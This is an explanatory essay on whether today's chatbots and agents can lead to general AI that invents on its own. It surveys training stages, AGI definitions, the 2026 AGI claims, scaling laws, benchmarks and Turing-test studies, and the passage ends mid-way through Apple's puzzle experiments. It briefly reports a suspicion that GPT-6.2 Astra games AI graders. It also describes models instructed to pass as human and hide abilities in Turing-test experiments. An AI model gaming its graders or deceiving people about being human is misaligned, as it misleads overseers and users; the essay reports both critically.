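# Can today's chatbots lead to general AI that invents on its own?

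## What the question asks and what today's chatbots are

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Each is built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and several of its rivals have said they aim to build AGI. Researchers disagree about whether language models can lead to it.

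Much of the disagreement is about whether chatbots can invent. An invention is a solution that works, is new to the world, and isn't obvious to experts. Language models learn from what people have already written, so it isn't clear at first how they could produce anything new to the world. Still, in September 2026 two of the industry's best-known executives announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Whether they were right depends partly on how these systems work and partly on what "AGI" means.

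### From predicting text to doing work

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first and largest is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model is trained to predict the next one. For example, the training text might say "She dropped an ice cube into the hot tea, and a minute later it had melted". Given everything before "melted", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that early in training it gives "melted" a probability of 0.001. The training program computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which here is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that "melted" becomes slightly more likely after similar text. If further training raises the probability to 0.7,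 the error falls to about 0.36. Pretraining repeats this step across an enormous amount of text. To write, the finished model uses its probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Nobody teaches the model about heat or ice, but a model that has learned that hot tea melts ice will guess the next word better than one that hasn't. This is why some researchers think next-word prediction is a special kind of task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that predicting text well requires much knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language also acquires a much broader ability. His opponents reply that a model can learn which sentences people write about ice without learning anything about ice.

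A pretrained model given a question may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, so the second stage of training teaches it to converse. Developers show it examples of good replies, and people then compare pairs of its answers. Developers use those comparisons to train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and they adjust the model towards answers that this network scores highly. OpenAI demonstrated the method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its earlier model GPT-3, and released ChatGPT late the same year.

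In the first two stages, people set the standard through what they wrote or what they liked. In the third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored, the standard is set by a checker, a procedure that reliably tells whether a proposed solution is right. The checker might compare the solution to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run a suite of tests on a piece of software. The model tries each problem many times, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the successful attempts. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, brought wide attention to models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI names pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on making a model do what people intend) as the research behind its flagship of September 2026.

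This third stage matters a lot for the argument about invention because an attempt that passes the checker gets its score whether or not any person would have written it. "It only predicts what a human would say" therefore no longer fully describes how these systems learn. But the method needs a checker, and plenty of valuable work, such as deciding which research question to spend the next two years on, doesn't have one.

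The last step turns the model into an agent, and it mostly happens outside the network. Engineers wrap the model in software, called a harness, that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, for instance to run a program or search the web. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, so whatever an agent finds out during a job survives only as text that the harness stores and feeds back in. How well the harness does this can greatly affect the result. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one puzzle test, depending on whether the harness let it keep its own reasoning between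 moves.

"Chatbot" is the name of a product, and a rather misleading one for the systems now in dispute. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can chat with Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. But Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model can also run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents", which are further agents that each do part of the job. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes the company's showpiece, in which an Anthropic engineer asked for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days, more than 1,000 subagents wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock. The result boots on a laptop and has file storage, network drivers and a windowed interface. Because Anthropic chose this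 demonstration, it shows what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, is dated 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for "your hardest projects" and reports tests on long workflows from consulting, finance and design. A program that only replies to messages almost by definition couldn't invent things on its own, since it waits for the next message, so the open question is whether agents could.

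### What would count as AGI

Four definitions come up repeatedly, and they ask for quite different things.

OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its aims, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into two requirements, broad ability across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. Very little paid work consists of inventing anything, so a system could meet this definition by outperforming humans at work such as accounts, contracts and customer service without ever having a new idea. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases the definition but changes "most" to "all". That change would add the work of research chemists and design engineers, so the system would have to be able to invent.

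In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale for AGI rather than a single threshold. They assess the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance, which they grade as "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman". A competent AGI does better than half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superhuman one does better than all of them. They rated the ChatGPT of that time as emerging. They also grade autonomy separately, from a tool under full human control to a fully independent agent. Invention counts only insofar as the people used for comparison can invent. Half of all skilled adults have never invented anything of note, so a system would need little inventive ability to reach the competent level. A superhuman system would have to outdo the best inventors alive, provided that research is among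 the tasks.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test, based on the psychology of human intelligence, scores systems on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems and storing new long-term memories. It is a demanding test of all-round competence, and a system can't make up for a serious gap in one ability by excelling in others. But it requires almost no invention, because most well-educated adults would fail a test that required more.

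François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests for AI, objects to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. ARC-AGI-3, the current test from the foundation he co-founded, applies this definition. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it measures how much experience a system needs by counting the actions it takes in an unfamiliar game. Of the four definitions, this one comes closest to invention, since inventors also have to cope with things nobody prepared them for. But each game has a goal and a solution that its designer already knows.

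None of the four definitions requires a system to invent or to choose what to invent. AGI could therefore arrive under any of them without settling whether AI can invent on its own. A system could also invent without being AGI if, for example, it produced hundreds of new theorems but was very bad at running an office.

### The claims of September 2026

Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his claim on 3 September, when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. According to Forlini, he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. The company's own position is less clear. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, took the launch to mean that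 OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, while Business Standard noted that the launch materials contain no such formal claim. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman recalled that the mathematician Alan Turing thought "intelligent" too ill-defined to use and proposed a test instead. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled too.

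Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on 6 September. He credited Astra, which he said had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In the same post he promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This was his second such announcement of the year, and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Huang sells the chips, so he has an obvious reason to say this. That doesn't make his claim false, but it does mean the claim carries no weight without an argument, and he didn't give one.

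The AGI Society, an association of researchers that runs the field's conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* in 2026. The paper notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. It then compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, to the employment test of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which asks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.

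One of the older proposals, the Lovelace Test, directly concerns invention. A system passes if it originates something that its designers cannot explain from its design. For this test and Turing's, the Society's table lists evidence from earlier GPT models but no result for Astra. The Society found that Astra had results on several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly evaluated it on others. It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem, but an unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced it, and Astra had formalised and verified the proof.

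Astra's scores on workplace tasks make it hard to argue that it meets the charter's standard of outperforming humans at *most* economically valuable work. The Society lists OpenAI's own figures: 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate business workflows. Scores are rising quickly, though. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released two months later.

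Astra's place on the DeepMind scale is less clear, because it is near the top in some fields and middling in others. On the learning-based view, its ARC-AGI-3 result is striking, since it needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize nevertheless said publicly, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The magazine also quoted the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who doubts that any single test could settle the matter because the G in AGI stands for "general".

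Critics of the announcements also have trouble with definitions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post from the research firm Forrester, complains that Marcus had helped develop the Hendrycks definition but then fell back on a harder list: ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The complaint is partly fair, since one of the tasks is to make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement, which few humans could claim to have done. But completing eight of the ten counts as strong evidence of generality, so a system could pass even this test without inventing anything.

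AGI, in the loosest of its older meanings, existed years before the announcements. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because even the first large language models, though barely articulate, could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Huang is right in that sense, but this doesn't show whether Astra can invent.

### Three questions in one

It therefore helps to set the word AGI aside for a while and take the title question apart.

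One question is whether such systems can invent at all. A system counts as inventing if the new and unobvious part of its product came from the system itself, no matter who set the problem or how much help it had.

To invent autonomously, a system must also choose the problem, test the solution and judge its worth. People can easily mistake long unsupervised runs for this. Fable 5.2 built an operating system in eight days of machine work, but a person chose the project, and several operating systems already existed. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* quotes a staff engineer at Shopify who describes refining a loose idea with the model over a few turns until he can say "ok, go do that". The model may need very little supervision after that, but the engineer supplied the initial idea and decided to pursue it.

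The third question is whether the present line of development leads to general AI that invents on its own. Someone could answer no to the first two questions today and yes to this one, or think that current systems already invent but expect them to stall before they can do so alone.

The main positions differ mostly over this last question. Optimists expect more computing power, data and training to keep yielding more ability, as they have so far. One of them, Brockman, says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go is over and "it is going to go to AGI". A second camp holds that chatbots imitate the form of human conversation without understanding what it is about, so better imitation brings them no closer to understanding. Others, most famously the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think that general intelligence needs a world model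 and that text is the wrong material to learn one from. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Chollet's objection concerns learning. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, shares it and tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and still learn and reason much better. Some people think today's systems only have to become good enough at AI research to build the systems that will reach general intelligence.

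## The case that today's systems are on the way to general intelligence

The optimists' case is older than ChatGPT. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Dario Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI, found that language models improve in a regular way as they grow. Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that talk of AI hitting a wall comes and goes while its abilities improve smoothly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a Google DeepMind team on mathematics and reasoning, defended a similar view against Yann LeCun in a debate in Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies* series.

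Proponents argue that a model has to represent what a text is about to predict it well, and that its accuracy improves predictably with more data and computing power. In their view, reinforcement learning and longer thinking then add skills that the text alone didn't teach. They also argue that the gaps critics pointed to have kept closing, so the remaining ones will probably close too.

### Why prediction might require a model of the world

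The sentence about the melting ice cube is a small example of the first step. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used to make the same point with a detective novel whose last page has the words "the murderer is" followed by a name. Every suspect's name fits the grammar, so a model that has kept track of the clues, alibis and motives has an advantage in predicting the right one.

The Decoder reports that Brown compares training to evolution. Evolution follows a simple rule, roughly "leave more offspring", and it produced eyes and brains. Training also follows a simple rule, "reduce the prediction error", and Brown thinks that at a large enough scale it can produce complicated machinery nobody designed. He cites studies of the "circuits" inside trained networks, which suggest that models develop their own internal pathways for doing mathematics.

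Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a small-scale 2022 test of the idea. Researchers trained an early GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model's internal activity nevertheless came to represent the board, and the model used that representation to play. In later work on driving directions in New York City, however, the models predicted turn-by-turn directions almost flawlessly even though their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes and physical impossibilities.

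I take these results to support a weaker claim than the optimists sometimes make, 

namely that prediction can produce a model of the world, though it needn't. Othello has 64 squares and strict rules, so a wrong picture of the board soon leads to an illegal move. Most car journeys follow ordinary routes, and a model can probably get nearly all of them right with a bad map.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), written shortly before ChatGPT appeared, surveys the separate dispute over whether any of this amounts to understanding. The optimists' argument holds if a model can use what it has represented to solve new problems, whether or not that counts as understanding.

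### The scaling law

The second step has a formula behind it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average prediction error per token on text the model hasn't seen, measured with the same negative logarithm that training uses. N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra error from having a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra error from having finite text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

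The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the network term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

The computing needed for training grows roughly with N times D, so halving the avoidable part of the error takes about a hundred times more computing. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (a geometric average) then rises from about 14% to about 16%, and E sets a ceiling of about 18%. Altman's logarithm means that each equal step takes a multiple of the computing used for the last one.

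The formula doesn't predict what a model with a given loss can do, which is what people most want to know. Nobody could tell from losses of 1.94 and 1.81 that one model will debug a program and the other won't. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats an objection he first made in 2022, that getting better at predicting words isn't the same as comprehension. He adds that the scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, conceded the second point in late 2024.

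The 2022 formula is now mostly out of date as a guide to the leading models. Its constants are specific to one type of network, one collection of text and one way of training, and methods have improved a great deal since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls around sixfold each year. The formula also covers only pretraining, while much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 came from what developers do afterwards. Sutskever himself now says that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

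### Skills that the text did not teach

Text mostly records finished work. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts that came before it, so a model that learns only from proofs gets little practice at noticing a dead end. Reinforcement learning gives the model that practice by having it make its own attempts, which a checker scores. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

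Longer thinking at answer time works together with it. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which isn't enough for a hard problem if the answer must come at once. Writing out its working gives the model more computation per question, and each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model can build on it, check it or abandon it. The effect is large. With the same parameters, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its low effort setting and 57 at its maximum on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

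Optimists also have an older precedent in DeepMind's AlphaZero. In 2017 it learned chess by playing, without studying human games, so it could not have been imitating human players when it beat the specialised chess program Stockfish. Brown makes the milder claim that language models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data.

Chess results can be checked perfectly, though. Marcus argued in 2025 that longer thinking had improved results in mathematics and coding because developers can generate huge amounts of verified data in those fields, and that it was unlikely to work as well on open-ended problems. So the case that today's systems are on the way to general intelligence depends heavily on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

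The evidence from November 2026 is mixed. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. The model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This looks like skills carrying over to new tasks, although the claim that the model wasn't explicitly trained on them comes from its developer.

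GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence against this case. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He suspects that it has become very good at producing whatever an AI grader rates highly. Reviewers at the media company Every called it a step back for writing, and Altman agreed that OpenAI needs to do more to make its models pleasant to work with. Some mathematicians and programmers love it, and this mix of strengths and weaknesses is roughly what Marcus would expect.

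### How fast ability has grown

Single benchmarks are poor at showing long trends because, as Epoch AI notes, they tend to saturate within one to three years. Once the best models all score near 100%, the test can't separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to avoid this problem. Epoch fits all the results at once, giving each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. These two values define an S-shaped curve that converts a model's ability into its expected score on that benchmark.

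Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means something only in comparison with other scores. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
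| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 |

The last figure comes from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2, performed about as well as Fable 5.2. The other rows come from Epoch's September 2026 data. Epoch refits the index as results arrive, so small differences between editions don't mean much.

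Epoch AI has measured the change of pace in two ways, and both show progress roughly doubling in speed. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds a break in the whole series in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. A later analysis separates models by type. The best reasoning models, which think at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best models without reasoning training gained 6 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Extending the newer trend line to mid-November 2026 gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is above the trend but just inside that interval.

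These numbers partly support Marcus. GPT-4.5, the last leading model without reasoning training, scored 137.6 in February 2025, about 5 points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. Pretraining alone was not enough to sustain the field's progress. But Marcus also thought that having models think longer probably couldn't solve the problem, and the best score has risen by more than 30 points since o1.

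Some individual gaps have also closed quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, no leading model reached 1% when it came out in March, but Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness in November. Other gaps have barely narrowed. Fable 5.2 raised Anthropic's best score on the Legal Agent Benchmark only from 6.4% to 7.2%, and it did slightly worse than its predecessors on two tests of medical work.

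### Data, cost and faulty tests

The most obvious objection is that developers will run out of text. In the scaling formula, if the amount of training data, D, stops growing, the data term stays the same however large the network becomes. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have produced around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun estimated that a large model is trained on about 30 trillion words.

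Optimists reply that models can now make up for a shortage of text by generating their own training data. Every scored attempt at a problem is new data, and the number of attempts isn't fixed. This is a good answer for mathematics and software, but other fields may not have enough ways to check the attempts.

Cost is a harder objection. Developers pay for pretraining once per model, but long thinking adds to the cost of every question. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task at its second-highest setting and $3.76 at its highest. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning is even more expensive. In OpenAI's charts for o1, he found that a tenfold increase in this training produced only about half the improvement of a tenfold increase in thinking. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking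 would take about 10,000 times more training.

Developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning by such large factors at first because they had spent so little on it. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, another tenfold increase requires building far more data centres. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, suggests for similar reasons that the acceleration since 2024 may be temporary.

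The optimists' reply rests mostly on Epoch's figures. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an expensive result soon becomes a cheap one. By OpenAI's own numbers, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. But making existing abilities cheaper doesn't guarantee that the next advance will be affordable, which is Ord's worry. The index shows no slowdown so far, though this is only weak evidence against him, since on his account the slowdown comes after developers have used up the cheap increases.

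The tests themselves can also be unreliable. In SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding ability, models try to fix real bugs from public software projects, and a test suite checks their repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

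Leaked problems make models look better than they are, while faulty tests make them look worse. FrontierMath had errors too, and Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 addressed them in 42% of the problems. Because the ECI draws on many benchmarks, including some that Epoch runs itself, one bad test can't distort it much. But Epoch concedes that developers can still train towards popular benchmarks in general, and averaging over many tests doesn't remove a bias that they share.

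### From a trend to a destination

Even if the data don't run out, the costs stay bearable and the tests are sound, the trend doesn't show that today's systems are on the way to general intelligence. The index has no maximum, and no score on it marks AGI. It also includes only tasks that someone has turned into a benchmark with a score between 0 and 1. The ability to choose a good research question is hard to test that way, so scores could keep rising for years without providing much evidence about it.

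Optimists answer that critics have long claimed permanent limits, many of which were overcome within a year or two. Transformer's article, though mostly about the doubters, acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It is therefore fair to ask sceptics to name a task that larger systems will still fail at, and to say for how long. LeCun names modelling the continuous physical world, which he believes token prediction can't capture.

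However, the line on Epoch's chart, which optimists cite, steepened because researchers found something new to scale, not just because one method got bigger. Without reasoning models, it would have risen less than half as fast. Continuing the trend may therefore take more ideas of that kind. Nobody can predict when they will come, although some optimists expect AI systems to help find them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

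## The case that chatbots only imitate conversation

Some linguists and philosophers reject the optimists' assumption that a model that predicts text well has learned something about what the text describes.

The argument is that a language model learns from text, so it can learn only the form of language, that is, which words occur and in what order. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside them, such as a thing in the world or what the speaker wants. A model trained on form therefore never learns meaning, no matter how much text it gets. It can still produce fluent sentences, which is why fluency is not evidence of understanding. People treat it as evidence because, until recently, everyone who spoke to them fluently did understand.

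Critics could be right that a chatbot's fluency isn't evidence either way about whether it understands, even if the rest of their argument is wrong. To show that chatbots don't understand, they also have to defend the claims that models learn only form and that form doesn't contain meaning.

### From the imitation game to the parrot

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the person, and must decide which is which. If the interrogator can't tell, Turing argued, nobody has grounds for calling only the person intelligent. As *Understanding Is a Process* points out, this argument assumes that taking part in natural conversation is evidence of intelligence.

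ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, soon cast doubt on that assumption. It looked for keywords and turned the user's own sentences into questions, so it might answer "I am unhappy" with "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. People now call this tendency to see a mind in a simple program the ELIZA effect.

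The philosopher John Searle gave the objection its best-known form in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would accept. He would pass Turing's test in Chinese without understanding a word, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still understand no Chinese.

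Philosophers still disagree about who won that exchange, but the answer matters less here because Searle meant his argument to cover every computer program, including one that controls a robot or simulates a brain. If he is right, switching from chatbots to some other kind of software wouldn't help.

The octopus thought experiment in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is aimed more directly at language models. The paper defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. Understanding means recovering i from e, but a body of text contains only the e's. In the thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers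 in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

A current chatbot will answer the bear question sensibly. Bender and Koller could say that it has merely seen far more text than the octopus did, including plenty of survival advice. That may be true, but if the octopus's failure to help was evidence that it didn't understand meaning, a chatbot's helpful answer should be some evidence that it does.

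Bender and Koller also conceded that computer code could give a learner partial "grounding", a link from form to something outside it. Collections of code include tests that pair a program's inputs with the right outputs, and a learner able to interpret those tests would have such a link. This concession has become more important because reinforcement learning on code now provides that link on a large scale, and agents get more of it whenever they run a program and see the result. For software, at least, models no longer learn only form. It is much harder to identify what could ground a word like "grief" in the same way.

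The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is mostly about the costs and biases of large models, but people remember the title. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Altman joked in a December 2022 post that he and his readers were stochastic parrots too. The joke raises a fair question, since nobody has shown that people don't also learn much of their language by prediction.

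### What a pass in the Turing test shows

In 2025 two cognitive scientists reported that language models had passed the standard form of Turing's test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then picked the one that seemed human. Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the AI system in 50% of games.

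Some of the models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. They later ran a second experiment with a 15-minute limit, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

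| System | Time limit | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
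| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person almost three times out of four. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, and some who mistook it for a person thought it was too rude to be an AI, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result.

The result is much weaker evidence about intelligence. The persona gave GPT-4.5 no new knowledge about the world, yet it doubled the model's success rate, so most of the difference must have come from manner. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so a model has to hide part of what it can do. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits people's expectations of a human. They don't attribute the result to superficial tricks alone, since a model wins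 only by seeming more human than an actual person.

The chatbots' conversations could also be told apart from human ones. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had software re-judge 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is, was right in 89%. The persona fooled Claude much as it had fooled people, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 59%, but it made little difference to GPTZero. The comparison favours the software somewhat, because newer models may have been trained on text from the older ones, but the transcripts did contain statistical traces of the machine that people missed.

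Smaller studies found similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a chatbot passed the Turing test in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions and judged each other. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, although human traits remained partly recognisable.

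All this supports the critics' point about fluency. *AI and its consequences for the written word* cites the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and notes that people now reverse it, inferring clear thinking from clear writing. That inference is invalid, though its conclusion may be true.

### Puzzles that get longer

A better test would give a model a problem whose difficulty the experimenter controls, and check every step of the answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The models had to write out every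 move without tools, and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

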